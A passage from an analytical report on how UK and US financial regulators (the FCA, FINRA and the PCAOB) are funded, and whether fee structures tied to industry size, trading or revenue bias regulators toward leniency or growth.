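| Firm with income of £20 million | £61,288 | £61,063 |
| Variable fees from the whole block | £107.2 million | £107.2 million |

The smaller firm pays a little more and the larger one a little less, and the FCA collects the same amount as before. If the FCA had kept the rate at £2.697, it would have collected about £216 million.

The formula doesn't stop the FCA from choosing a bigger budget when the industry's growth would cover it without higher rates. In the latest year advisers' income rose by about 5%, while their block's share of the budget rose by 0.5%. The FCA could have raised £2.3 million more by keeping the rate at the previous year's £2.754, but it cut the rate by 2.1%. Nobody outside the FCA can veto the total, so only the FCA's own restraint, criticism from firms and the possibility that ministers will intervene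 keep the budget down.

The longer record is harder to interpret. The budget has grown by 77% since 2014/15, when it was £446.4 million, without adjusting for inflation. The FCA attributes recent increases mainly to inflation and new duties. In 2024/25 it raised its budget by 10.7%, and the rate for banks rose by about as much because their deposits had shrunk slightly, according to figures reproduced by Financial Planning Today. This is some evidence against the idea that the budget follows the size of the industry, but it also shows that the FCA can justify a large increase without industry growth.

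### Scaling the fee to the firm

The FCA usually sets each threshold so that 35% to 45% of the firms in a block pay only the minimum fee, reasoning that small firms take up little of its time. The minimum has risen sharply. In 2014 the Association of Professional Financial Advisers, a trade body, calculated that a firm with £200,000 of income would pay an annual fee of £1,269, which it gave as an example of a falling fee (APFA 2014). The same firm now pays almost twice as much, and nearly all of the increase comes from the minimum fee, which was £1,000 in 2014. The FCA says that the minimum should cover the basic cost of regulating any firm. In 2026 it rejected a trade body's request to delay the last step of the increase and cover the gap from its reserves.

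In some blocks every firm pays a flat fee, which does not change as the firm grows. A small payment company owes £652. The Society of Lloyd's, which runs the London insurance market, has a block to itself and owes £443,963.

The FCA charges some large firms less per unit of business than smaller ones, and others more. For companies listed on the main equity market, the rate falls steeply as market value rises. A company worth £5 billion pays about £95,000 a year, and one worth £50 billion pays about £105,000, or 11% more. Firms that hold clients' money get a 50% discount on amounts above £1 billion. Banks instead pay a premium of 25% on deposits above £1.58 billion and 65% on deposits above £13.4 billion, because the FCA concentrates its supervision on the banks whose failure would do most damage. In its March consultation on the fees, the FCA (2026) justified both the discounts and the premiums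 on the grounds that they match fees to the work firms require.

Firms report most of these sizes to the FCA, either in their regular returns or on a form that it sends out in January. Under the 2025/26 rules in the FCA Handbook, if a firm doesn't report, the FCA calculates its fee as if its business had grown by 10% since the previous year, and adds £250. A firm that had grown much faster could pay less by not reporting, but it would be breaking a rule, and its senior managers are responsible for the accuracy of the data.

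When a firm understates its size, its competitors pay higher fees and the FCA loses no income. A regulator that charges a fixed rate would lose income, so it has a financial reason to check firms' figures. The FCA's reasons for checking are instead fairness between firms and its need for accurate returns in order to supervise them.

### Regulatory effort or ability to pay

Firms within a block pay broadly according to size. The FCA aims to charge each block the cost of regulating its activity, so rates can seem out of line with firms' ability to pay. For each pound of income above the thresholds, a mortgage broker pays more than four times as much as an investment adviser and nearly eight times as much as an insurance broker. Companies that pursue compensation claims for consumers pay £17.70 per £1,000 of turnover. Their rate rose by 18% in the latest year because their turnover fell by 12%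 while the cost of regulating them rose slightly.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether these shares reflect the FCA's work on each block. The FCA mostly carries forward the previous year's split and adjusts it for exceptions. Unlike the NRC's, its fee papers do not show the staff hours behind each share. When a trade body asked in 2026 for a clearer breakdown and an explanation of any cross-subsidy between blocks, the FCA referred it to its work programme, its online explanations and its report to the Treasury.

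At least one group of firms pays for work on another. Mortgage and insurance brokers contribute to the £9 million that the FCA budgeted in 2026/27 for the new cryptoasset rules. Most crypto firms can't yet pay an annual fee because the regime only starts in October 2027, so other firms have to finance the preparation. Applicants for a licence also pay less than the cost of handling their applications, and existing firms cover the rest, even though some of the applicants will compete with them. The FCA defends this as a way to keep the market open to newcomers, which is a reasonable argument.

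In February 2014 Andrew Tyrie, the chairman of the House of Commons Treasury Committee, accused the FCA of overcharging advisers and asked for a refund, according to Reichman's *FCA confirms fees for advisers; will not reimburse 'overcharged' fees*. The advisers' block had paid £83.6 million in 2013/14. The FCA reduced the block's share to £68 million for the following year, mainly by moving the cost of supervising client money into a new block, according to COVER's *Adviser FCA fees down 19% after fee block realignment*. A one-off project charge of £3.7 million also ended.

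Advisers welcomed the cut, but their trade body, APFA, argued that their fee block still paid too much, at 15% of the FCA's budget, and that the reduction should cover earlier years too. Trade bodies for several groups of firms, including advisers, also wanted narrower blocks that would separate firms serving ordinary customers from those dealing with professionals. In June APFA asked the FCA to reconsider its decision to drop a fundamental review of how it sets fees.

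The FCA (2014) refused nearly all of this. It noted that advisers shared the block with much larger brokers and dealers, and estimated that advisers paid only about £6 million of the £68 million, although they made up 55% of the firms. It would not subdivide the block because it considered 16 groups of authorised firms detailed enough. It also refused to pay a refund, arguing that a new block always produces winners and losers, and that this does not mean some firms had been overcharged in the past. It defended using a firm's size as a proxy for the harm the firm would do if it failed.

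The £6 million figure refutes the complaint about the 15%, since most of that money came from other firms. But the FCA did not say what supervising advisers cost, so it is unclear whether £6 million was the right amount. Size may also be a poor guide to the risk of bad advice, because many small firms can together give bad advice to many customers. Advisers' fees fell partly because the FCA had pooled them with bigger firms, which lowered the average rate. A firm's bill therefore depends on how the FCA groups firms into blocks. The FCA's total was the same however it grouped them, so it could judge the dispute without a financial interest in the outcome.

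### A growth objective without a growth incentive

In 2023 Parliament gave the FCA a secondary objective of advancing the UK's international competitiveness and growth. The FCA must pursue it as far as reasonably possible, in ways compatible with its main aims, which include protecting consumers and keeping markets honest. Whenever it consults on new rules, it must also explain how they serve the objective. In November 2024 the Chancellor also recommended that the FCA create an environment that helps growth, partly by encouraging new and innovative firms.

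The FCA has taken this up openly. In its work programme for 2026/27, the FCA (2026) lists "supporting growth" as one of four priorities, with a more competitive financial industry among the intended results. It plans to:

- speed up stock market listings by removing a seven-day wait for research;
- simplify the rules on securitisation, the packaging of loans into tradable securities, which played a large part in the 2008 crisis;
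- revise the capital and pay rules for investment firms;
- help create provisional licences that let new firms operate for up to 18 months while they work towards the full standards.

The FCA is tightening other rules at the same time. Since July 2026, buy-now-pay-later lenders have had to check that borrowers can afford the repayments. The FCA is also working on compensation for customers who were sold car finance.

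None of the growth measures would raise the FCA's income. A regulator can therefore acquire a growth bias from its legal duties alone. Its officials may feel that bias as strongly as one created by a levy, because they have to defend their record in public to ministers who have asked for growth.

The objection to such a duty is that its benefits are easier to see than its harms. Within months, ministers can count new listings and firms that have moved to London, while the harm from a looser rule may take years to appear and is hard to trace to one decision. A supervisor who must also help the industry compete may hesitate to impose a protection that New York or Singapore lacks. Making the duty "secondary" is meant to prevent this, but the word doesn't specify how much consumer protection the FCA may risk for a given amount of growth, so much depends on who runs the FCA.

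The case for the duty is that excessive caution also harms people by denying them useful loans or investments, and a regulator that thinks only about failures can overlook that harm. Strict rules can also support growth by preventing crashes. Any bias towards growth at the FCA is at least written into statute, so critics can challenge it and Parliament can repeal it, whereas income from a fixed-rate levy can influence officials even when their legal duties mention only safety.

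The FCA divided a fixed total among fee blocks in 2014 and still does, so the funding formula can't explain any loosening that followed the 2023 change in the law. Comparing the years before and after the change wouldn't isolate the effect of the new objective, because ministers were also pressing for growth in other ways. A regulator funded by a fixed-rate levy may likewise favour growth because its government told it to, rather than because its income grows with the industry.

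## FINRA: a regulator paid from its members' revenues and trades

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, not-for-profit regulator of American broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or on their own account. Most of its income comes from charges on its members' revenues, trades and staff, at rates it sets in advance. These charges bring in more money when markets boom, which gives FINRA a financial stake in the industry's growth that the NRC and the FCA largely lack. Its income rose by 40% between 2021 and 2025, while the number of its disciplinary cases continued a long decline. This could be because FINRA went easy on a growing industry, but it could also have other causes.

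### A private regulator with a public supervisor

FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its member firms. The SEC, a government agency, supervises it. At the end of 2025 FINRA had 3,184 member firms with 639,723 registered representatives, the staff who deal in securities, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* (2026). Few broker-dealers can do business without belonging to FINRA, so expulsion can put a firm out of the industry.

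Congress at first expected the SEC to stay in the background. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges police themselves, and the Maloney Act extended self-regulation to trading outside the exchanges, leading to the creation of FINRA's predecessor. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts that gaps later became apparent in the private bodies' work, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over their rules and disciplinary decisions.

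The SEC reviews and approves FINRA's rules, usually after public comment, and hears appeals against its final disciplinary decisions, according to FINRA's *2024 Annual Financial Report*. The SEC also examines FINRA's budget, governance and pay, and every three years the GAO reports to Congress on how well it does this. But FINRA's board approves the budget. FINRA must file every fee change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. A change can take effect as soon as FINRA files it, as happened in 2020 with increases that FINRA began to charge only in 2022.

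FINRA's board consists of industry governors and public governors. Industry governors work for member firms of different sizes, and the firms elect some of them. FINRA says the public governors balance the board. An industry governor can chair it, as Scott Curtis, the chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James Financial, did when FINRA published its 2024 accounts. People from member firms also sit on FINRA's advisory committees and help judge some disciplinary cases. FINRA values their expertise, but the arrangement also gives the industry a say in how strictly FINRA regulates, so any leniency could result from that influence as easily as from FINRA's reliance on industry fees.

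### Charges on revenue, trades and staff

The Gross Income Assessment is an annual charge on a firm's previous-year revenue, excluding commodities business, at rates that vary by revenue tier. The Trading Activity Fee is a monthly charge on trades, so it rises with the number of shares that change hands. The Personnel Assessment is an annual charge on registered representatives, and larger firms pay less per representative. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) gives the income from each, excluding FINRA's subsidiaries.

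| $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross Income Assessment | 198.4 | 237.7 | 262.7 | 432.5 | 524.6 | 576.5 |
| Trading Activity Fee | 359.4 | 335.1 | 330.2 | 384.3 | 508.5 | 438.6 |
| Personnel Assessment | 82.2 | 87.9 | 102.2 | 122.1 | 123.0 | 147.1 |
| All operating revenue, after rebates | 1,153.3 | 1,104.8 | 1,142.1 | 1,406.5 | 1,616.0 | 1,623.4 |
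| Operating expenses | 988.8 | 1,085.0 | 1,208.0 | 1,320.0 | 1,341.4 | 1,224.1 |

The rest of the operating revenue comes from fees for services such as exams, registrations and reviews of share offerings, and from other regulators that hire FINRA. Some of the service fees also rise and fall with the market. In 2025 they grew partly because more companies went public.

Member firms' revenues almost doubled, from $398.5 billion in 2021 to $776.8 billion in 2025. FINRA bases its Gross Income Assessment on the previous year's revenue, so these figures determine the assessments for 2022 and 2026. The average charge rose from about 60 cents per $1,000 of revenue in 2022 to about 74 cents in 2026. If it had stayed at 60 cents, revenue growth alone would have raised the assessment from $237.7 million to about $463 million. Two-thirds of the increase therefore came from the industry's growth, and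 the rest, about $113 million, came from the higher average rate.

Revenue from the Trading Activity Fee is less predictable. It fell between 2021 and 2023, even though FINRA had planned to raise the fee from 2022, and then grew by 54% in two years as trading reached record levels. FINRA expects this revenue to fall again in 2026.

The SEC also charges a fee on securities transactions, which FINRA collects from its members and passes to the Treasury. The SEC has to match its fees to the budget Congress votes, so heavy trading lowers the rate. In May 2025 the rate fell from $27.80 per million dollars traded to zero, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report*. FINRA's own fee stayed in force, and income from it rose by $124 million over the year.

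FINRA only partly fits the fixed-rate formula. From 2021 to 2025 its operating revenue grew by 40% and its members' revenues by 95%, so the amount it collected for every $100 its members earned fell from about 29 cents to about 21 cents. Charges per head, service fees and rebates all weaken the link between FINRA's revenue and its members' revenues. The link is still strong enough to throw off FINRA's forecasts. In 2025 it budgeted for revenue of $1,461 million and a small draw on its reserves, but it received about $155 million more revenue than it had budgeted.

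### Years of losses

FINRA sold its interests in the Nasdaq stock market between 2000 and 2006 and invested the proceeds. It later used this money to cover deficits and postpone fee increases.

In October 2020, FINRA expected a structural deficit of $225 million by 2024, which would persist without higher fees (ThinkAdvisor, *FINRA Moves Ahead on BD Fee Hike*, 2020). It proposed to close the gap with fee increases phased in from 2022 to 2024. Between 2021 and 2023, operating expenses grew by 22% while operating revenue fell by 1%. The audited accounts showed operating losses of $60 million in 2022 and $119 million in 2023, according to Funds Society. FINRA attributed part of the cost to new duties from the SEC, including a rule on how brokers treat ordinary customers. Investment gains reduced the total loss for 2023 to $22.2 million.

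FINRA's budgeted workforce grew during these lean years, from 3,736 in 2021 to 4,200 in 2023, so its reserves protected it for a time from the fall in trading. But the reserves also give it a second stake in rising markets, because it holds some of them in shares. The portfolio gained 8.8% in 2025, and investment returns supplied $222.2 million of FINRA's $252.8 million net income. The portfolio ended the year at $2.3 billion, enough for about 19 months of spending at the rate planned for 2026; the board aims for at least 12.

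### A fee increase, then rebates

In November 2024 FINRA filed another set of fee increases, to run from 2025 to 2029. It argued that spending would otherwise outpace revenue and that reserves alone could no longer fill the gap. FINRA (2024) told the SEC that it planned to collect more than 90% of the extra money in 2026 or later. According to *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike* (Barnes, 2026), the plan would bring in about $450 million more a year by 2029. The trading fee would supply $186 million of this, the charge on revenue $80 million and the charge on staff $52 million. Service fees, such as those for exams and arbitration, would also rise. The Wealth Advisor (2024), a trade publication, put the median increase at 3.9% for smaller firms and about 5% for midsize ones.

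Markets then did better than FINRA had forecast. In April 2025 its board approved a rebate of $50 million on the previous year's fees, and in March 2026 it returned another $100 million. The second rebate refunded each firm's $1,200 minimum annual fee in full and divided the rest in proportion to the other regulatory fees each firm had paid. The audited accounts, which include FINRA's subsidiaries and charge both rebates to 2025, show operating revenue of $1,663.0 million for that year, 2.7% more than in 2024.

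The rebates make FINRA's income behave more like a fixed total, but no rule requires the board to pay them. Latvia's regulator, by contrast, must by law return any surplus above a set threshold to the utilities. FINRA's board can also cut future fees, spend the money on operations or add it to reserves. Its 2026 budget adds $165 million to reserves, even as the planned fee increases take effect.

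FINRA's spending does not fit Niskanen's view that officials always want a larger budget. In 2025, with revenue at its highest level in at least five years, FINRA offered staff buyouts and merged departments. Its headcount fell from about 4,200 to 3,700, and it budgeted 10% less for operating expenses in 2026 than in 2025. It will also spend $140 million on technology and other projects and $94 million on one-off costs. The rebates and cuts are closer to what member firms would want from a regulator whose board includes their representatives, though a board of outsiders might also have cut costs and returned a surplus.

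### The enforcement record

FINRA's cases multiplied after the 2008 financial crisis and then declined. In 2015 it brought more than 1,300 disciplinary actions. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which defends brokers and counts FINRA's cases every year, found 552 in 2024 and 431 in 2025, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). The last three rows of the table use FINRA's own figures.

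| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplinary actions | 552 | 431 |
| Fines | $59 million | $75 million |
| Fines without the Robinhood case | $59 million | $50 million |
| Fines of $1 million or more | 15 | 10 |
| Restitution to customers | $23 million | $15 million |
| People barred from the industry | 182 | 187 |
| Firms expelled | 4 | 1 |
| Cases referred to other authorities | 1,369 | 1,729 |

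The total value of fines rose, but it would have fallen by 15% without a $26 million fine on the online broker Robinhood for failures in its supervision and anti-money-laundering controls. CIO's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* also reported that total monetary sanctions rose by 77% to $154 million and attributed this largely to Robinhood. But the $26 million fine accounts for less than half of the increase, which was about $67 million.

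### Does the money explain the decline?

FINRA's income gives it little reason to drop an individual case. If it expelled a firm with 0.1% of the industry's revenue (about $780 million a year) and all that business vanished, FINRA would lose roughly $1.6 million, or 0.1% of its income. In practice, most of the firm's customers would move to other members, and FINRA would collect its charges from them instead. Fining a firm or suspending a broker would cost FINRA even less. The incentive is stronger with the very largest members, because FINRA would lose more money if they left.

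A growth bias would more plausibly affect FINRA's rules. If a new rule reduced share trading by 5%, the Trading Activity Fee would bring in about $25 million less a year at 2025 levels. The fee also gives FINRA a financial reason to welcome trading outside normal hours, which now accounts for about a fifth of activity. This incentive doesn't show that FINRA has written lenient rules, which the SEC would have to approve anyway, but counts of disciplinary cases could not reveal a bias in the rules.

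The timing also fits poorly. FINRA's income was flat from 2021 to 2023, and it lost money in two of those years, yet the number of cases fell steadily through the decade. Rising income could at most have added to a decline already under way.

A rising stock market might explain both trends. It increases the revenues and trading that fund FINRA, and it makes customers less likely to complain or to discover that a broker cheated them. Brian Rubin, a partner at Eversheds Sutherland, cited the strong market as one reason for the fall in cases. The rise in cases after 2008 fits this explanation, since crashes expose misconduct that went unnoticed while the market was rising. That rise does not fit Peltzman's expectation that regulation favours consumers in expansions and producers in depressions, although he was writing about prices, not misconduct.

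Rubin also pointed to a fall in the number of firms and registered representatives. The number of firms fell by only 2% in the latest year and 6% since 2021, which explains little of the 22% drop in cases. FINRA brought about 170 cases per 1,000 firms in 2024 and 135 in 2025. The number of registered representatives rose instead, to the highest on record.

The change of government in Washington probably contributed to the fall in FINRA's cases. The SEC, whose budget comes from Congress and doesn't rise with the market, brought 313 stand-alone cases in the year to September 2025, 27% fewer than the year before and the fewest in ten years. This suggests that FINRA's cases would have fallen even without its fee system. But a new administration in 2025 can't explain why FINRA's cases began falling years earlier.

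FINRA also did not replace many small cases with fewer large ones. The number of fines of $1 million or more fell by a third, and the average fine per case, excluding Robinhood, rose only from about $107,000 to $116,000.

There is better evidence that FINRA now deals with some misconduct in other ways. Rubin said it works with firms to fix problems before they reach enforcement, and FINRA has expanded its Rapid Remediation Program, which lets firms settle potentially widespread problems informally. Career-ending bars on individuals rose slightly from 2024 to 2025. FINRA also referred 26% more cases to the SEC and other authorities, although the category it reported for 2025 may be slightly broader. These figures suggest that FINRA dropped mainly the less serious cases.

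However, an industry-friendly regulator would also prefer remediation. Restitution fell by more than a third, which is the most worrying figure for customers, but a rising market also leaves fewer losses to repay. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know what share of customer complaints leads to a case, and whether that share fell when FINRA's income rose. FINRA reviewed about 15,000 complaints in 2025, but without comparable figures for earlier years, the falling case count is weak evidence of bias.

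### Too lenient or too heavy

Congress strengthened the SEC's powers in 1975 partly because of complaints that self-regulators were too lenient. Critics who still think so can point to falling case counts, the industry's seats on FINRA's board and FINRA's financial stake in trading. Rubin, a defence lawyer, expects state regulators to bring more cases where they see a need that federal regulators are not meeting.

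Much of the current litigation comes from the opposite side. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that opposes the power of federal agencies, argues that FINRA punishes people without a judge, a jury or much supervision. Its *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes the case of Frank Black, who owned a small securities firm in North Carolina. FINRA took four years to investigate him and impose sanctions of more than $70,000. His first appeal to the SEC took another four years, and repeating part of the process at both bodies took two more. The group also claims that the SEC's commissioners know nothing about most FINRA investigations while they are going on. The group is not a neutral source, because it wants the courts to curb FINRA, but ten years is a long time for a dispute of that size.

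In a brief reproduced in New Civil Liberties Alliance's *Mark Cuban, Top Legal Advocates Back NCLA Case for Jury-Trial Rights* (2026), the investor Mark Cuban argued that such proceedings weigh most on small firms. He wrote that established firms can treat a long agency case as a cost of doing business, while a new firm facing ruin will rationally settle even if it might have won. The burden may be real, but it cannot explain much of the fall in the number of small firms, from 3,048 in 2021 to 2,832 in 2025. FINRA expelled one of the 163 firms that left in 2025. Some left because of mergers, and others may have found the fixed costs of compliance too high, which is a complaint about rules more than about enforcement.

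Cuban's argument implies that a regulator can be too harsh on small firms and too lenient on large ones. Small firms that cannot afford to fight would settle weak cases, while large firms could contest strong ones. Fees on revenue and trading would add to this imbalance, because FINRA loses almost no income when a small firm closes. This could be tested by comparing sanctions for similar offences at large and small firms, but not from total case counts.

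FINRA has responded mainly to the criticism that it regulates too heavily. It has signalled that it may accept outside proposals to give firms more information about their cases and make it easier for them to earn credit for cooperating, according to Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*.

### Alpine Securities v. FINRA

The leading challenge to FINRA's authority comes from Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City broker-dealer. In 2019 FINRA accused it of charging unreasonable fees, trading without permission and taking customers' assets. In March 2022 a FINRA panel upheld such charges and expelled the firm. It also imposed a cease-and-desist order and set the restitution that Alpine owed at over $2.3 million. Alpine appealed within FINRA and, in October 2022, sued FINRA. In April 2023 FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel Alpine, having concluded that the firm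 had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and collected over $4 million in unreasonable charges.

In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges were unanimous on this point but divided on FINRA's wider powers, according to the law firm Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The ruling relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, under which a private body may use government power only if a public agency keeps control of it. FINRA changed its rules to require SEC review before a fast-track expulsion takes effect. Alpine asked the Supreme Court to stop the whole disciplinary case, but the Court declined to intervene in June 2025. The Trump administration had supported FINRA on that question, according to InvestmentNews' *Supreme Court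 slaps down brokerage's appeal vs. FINRA expulsion case*.

The remaining constitutional claims went back to a lower court. On 23 April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell ruled for FINRA on seven of Alpine's eight counts and dismissed the suit, as AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reported. She held that FINRA is a private body, that its officers therefore need no presidential appointment, and that it is subordinate to the SEC "at every turn". She found that her court lacked jurisdiction over the eighth count, which claimed a right to a jury trial, and that Alpine would have to raise it directly in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026).

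One of Alpine's lawyers said the firm would appeal to the D.C. Circuit, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. Alpine has also contested its expulsion before the SEC, where it filed a brief in July 2025. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in similar cases, called the SEC review that Howell relied on "symbolic at best". He argued that the SEC works from a record FINRA compiled while giving the defence fewer chances than a court would. If an appeals court agreed, the SEC would have to supervise cases more closely, and more decisions would pass to an agency whose budget does not grow with trading, though none of Alpine's claims would change how FINRA is funded.

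The jury-trial question may reach the Supreme Court in another case. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit appeals court upheld sanctions on Eric Smith, a firm owner who had never registered with FINRA, but expressed doubts about in-house trials (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). Smith lost on that point because he had not first raised it with the SEC. In October a penalised broker asked the Supreme Court to consider FINRA's power to impose fines, arguing that going to the SEC first would have been "futile" (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

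## The US audit regulator: charging listed companies instead of audit firms

An auditor checks whether a company's published accounts are accurate. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies in the United States, writes auditing standards and punishes violations. Like FINRA, it is a private body that the SEC supervises, but it takes very little money from the firms it oversees. The listed companies they audit pay most of its costs through a levy with a fixed total. Congress chose this design in 2002, after the accounting profession had paid for its own overseer for 25 years and had once withheld the money. Audit firms no longer have influence over the budget, but the SEC still has a great deal of it.

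### When the profession paid

In the mid-1970s, bribery scandals and bankruptcies led Congress to ask whether auditors needed more regulation. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's main association, responded in 1977 with a system of self-regulation. Firms that audited listed companies joined the AICPA's SEC Practice Section and reviewed one another's quality controls. A Public Oversight Board, with five members from outside the profession, oversaw the section. The section's membership dues paid for the board, according to GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002).

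Early in 2000 an SEC review of the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers found more than 8,000 violations of the rules on investing in audit clients. The SEC then asked for a review of auditors' independence at the eight largest firms, which the Public Oversight Board would arrange. On 3 May the section's director wrote to the board that the section would not pay any invoice that included this work until both sides had decided to go ahead with the reviews and everyone had agreed on the plan. In the same letter, the director put off the board's request for a firm to volunteer to help revise the plan (Brumbeloe, 2000). The firms facing review could therefore use their association's control of the money to bargain over what the reviewers would examine.

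The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, said the letter raised "serious questions as to the profession's commitment to self-regulation", and the AICPA soon restored the funding, according to Journal of Accountancy's *SEC Renews Push for More Oversight of Auditors* (2000). The section maintained that it had only suspended payment. James Schiro, the head of PricewaterhouseCoopers, which had already been through its review, publicly urged the other large firms to pay their share, according to Consulting Magazine's *Auditor Independence* (2008).

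The dispute had a longer effect on the board's budget. In August 2000 an expert panel recommended that the board set its own budget and that the profession be required to fund it on a "no-strings-attached" basis. Instead, the charter the AICPA approved in February 2001 capped the budget at $5.2 million a year. The board told the GAO that the cap was proposed by the AICPA and at least one of the five largest firms. The SEC's chief accountant at the time said Levitt saw the cap as a way to get the firms to agree to a charter at all.

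The cap left little room for the kind of unscheduled review that the firms had just resisted. It was more than 50% above the board's regular spending, but special studies had brought the total for fiscal 2000 to within about $700,000 of it. Only the section and the AICPA could raise the cap. The board expected them to do so if necessary, because they would not want another public quarrel over funding, and the events of May 2000 gave it some reason to think so.

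The energy company Enron collapsed late in 2001. In January 2002 the SEC's chairman proposed a new oversight body without consulting the Public Oversight Board, which voted three days later to disband. GAO's *Accounting Profession* judged the self-regulatory system "broken" and said the government needed to create a replacement. Funding was only one of the system's weaknesses. It could not compel witnesses or documents, and the Public Oversight Board had no authority over the AICPA's disciplinary work, so the system might have missed Enron's problems even with an unlimited budget.

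### How the accounting support fee works

Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, after a second accounting scandal, at the telecoms company WorldCom. Under Section 109 of the act, the PCAOB drafts a budget each year and the SEC approves it. The PCAOB then subtracts the registration and annual fees it received from audit firms the previous year. It can collect up to the full remainder through the accounting support fee, a levy on listed companies and, since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, on broker-dealers. Congress does not vote on the budget. Penalties on auditors fund accounting scholarships, not the PCAOB's budget.

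The tariff base is stock-market value for listed companies and net capital (roughly, the liquid funds that a firm must keep as a cushion) for broker-dealers. A company's bill is

F = A × m / M

where *A* is the total due from all listed companies, *m* is the company's average market value over the previous calendar year, and *M* is the sum of those values for every company that pays. Under the rules in PCAOB's *Section 7. Funding*, companies worth $75 million or less owe nothing. Investment funds owe nothing up to $500 million, and above that the PCAOB counts only a tenth of their value.

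For 2026, *A* is $280.3 million. If *M* were $60 trillion, a round number chosen for illustration, the bills would look like this.

| Payer | Value | Bill for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized company | $10 billion | $46,700 |
| Investment fund | $10 billion | $4,700 |
| Giant company | $4 trillion | $18.7 million |

As with the FCA's blocks, the total charged does not depend on the market's value, and a company's share rises only if its value grows faster than the market. When the PCAOB receives more than its approved budget, it must hold the excess and deduct it from the next year's fee.

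Listed companies can't withhold payment as the accounting profession did in 2000. They need a clean audit opinion, and an auditor may not sign one while the company's bill from the regulator is overdue, apart from one short grace period.

### What the audit firms still pay

The act explains the purpose of the levy only for the body that sets accounting standards, which draws on a similar fee. Congress wanted that body to have "an independent, stable source of funding". The same reasoning fits the PCAOB, whose predecessor had neither independent nor stable funding. When the PCAOB wrote its funding rule in 2003, it added that a company's size may indicate how complex its audit is, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule on Funding*. On that view, large companies pay more partly because their audits take more effort to oversee.

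Audit firms' fees cover a small part of the PCAOB's budget. In 2025 the budget was $399.7 million and the accounting support fee was $374.9 million (Bramwell, 2024, *SEC OKs PCAOB Budget for 2025*). The act requires the PCAOB to deduct audit firms' fees from its budget before setting the support fee, so those fees can have supplied at most the $24.8 million difference, or 6% of the budget. At the end of 2025, 1,444 firms were registered with the PCAOB, and 60% of them performed no audits that it oversees (Accounting Today, 2026).

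Charging listed companies instead of audit firms changes the PCAOB's incentives, even if audit firms would pass a levy on to their clients in higher prices. Suppose the PCAOB barred one of the largest audit firms from the market. If that firm had been paying a large share of the budget, the PCAOB would lose that income or have to collect it from the firm's rivals. Under the present system, the firm's clients would hire other auditors and owe the same fee, so the PCAOB can close an audit firm of any size and lose almost no income.

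The PCAOB's income could still become concentrated among the largest listed companies. When it sent some of its first invoices to more than 8,500 companies, the top 1,000 paid 87% of the total and nearly two-thirds of companies paid $1,000 or less, according to Euromoney. But if one of the largest companies left the market, the others would cover its share, and each bill would rise only a little.

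### Are listed companies neutral payers?

A listed company's bill is small and does not depend on how strictly the PCAOB treats its auditor. The $10 billion company in the example pays less than 0.0005% of its value. Its shareholders, who ultimately bear the cost, rely on honest accounts. These are good reasons to expect companies and their shareholders to put little pressure on the PCAOB.

But companies also buy audits, and stricter auditing standards can make an audit longer and more intrusive, at an extra cost that could easily exceed the support fee. The managers who deal with the auditor may prefer an accommodating one, even when shareholders would not. Levitt argued in 2000 that auditors were overlooking flaws in accounts because they didn't want to displease clients who might buy consulting from the same firm.

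That dispute offers some evidence of which side companies take. The Financial Executives Institute, an association of senior finance managers, surveyed more than 200 large companies and found that 85% bought consulting services from their own auditors. Its president, Phillip Livingston, defended companies' freedom to do so. He told the Journal of Accountancy that he hoped the SEC would write best practices into its rules instead of pursuing further oversight. He also said that most finance chiefs would cancel a consulting contract if a single member of the board's audit committee had doubts about it. Livingston spoke for managers, not shareholders, and his evidence dates from before Enron, but it suggests that listed companies care how strictly their auditors are supervised.

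Companies can't act on that preference by withholding the fee, but they can complain to the SEC or Congress about the cost of audits. The SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, is receptive to such complaints. In *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, Atkins (2026) wrote that the fee "functions as a tax on public companies and broker-dealers" and that regulators must avoid placing excessive burdens on businesses.

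### The SEC's control of the budget

The SEC takes part in setting the PCAOB's budget long before the final vote. For 2026, the process began in March 2025, when the PCAOB described its plans and the SEC answered with budget guidance. The PCAOB then submitted a preliminary budget, SEC staff reviewed it, and in November the SEC responded with a "passback" letter. The PCAOB adopted its budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the PCAOB must also report every quarter on its activities and important differences between planned and actual spending.

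Atkins had signalled in July 2025 that he expected the SEC to examine board members' pay. As an SEC commissioner in 2007, he had voted against the PCAOB's budget over their pay. The board's members cut their own pay in the unanimous December vote. The pay figures below come from *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*, by the journalist Soyoung Ho (2025).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
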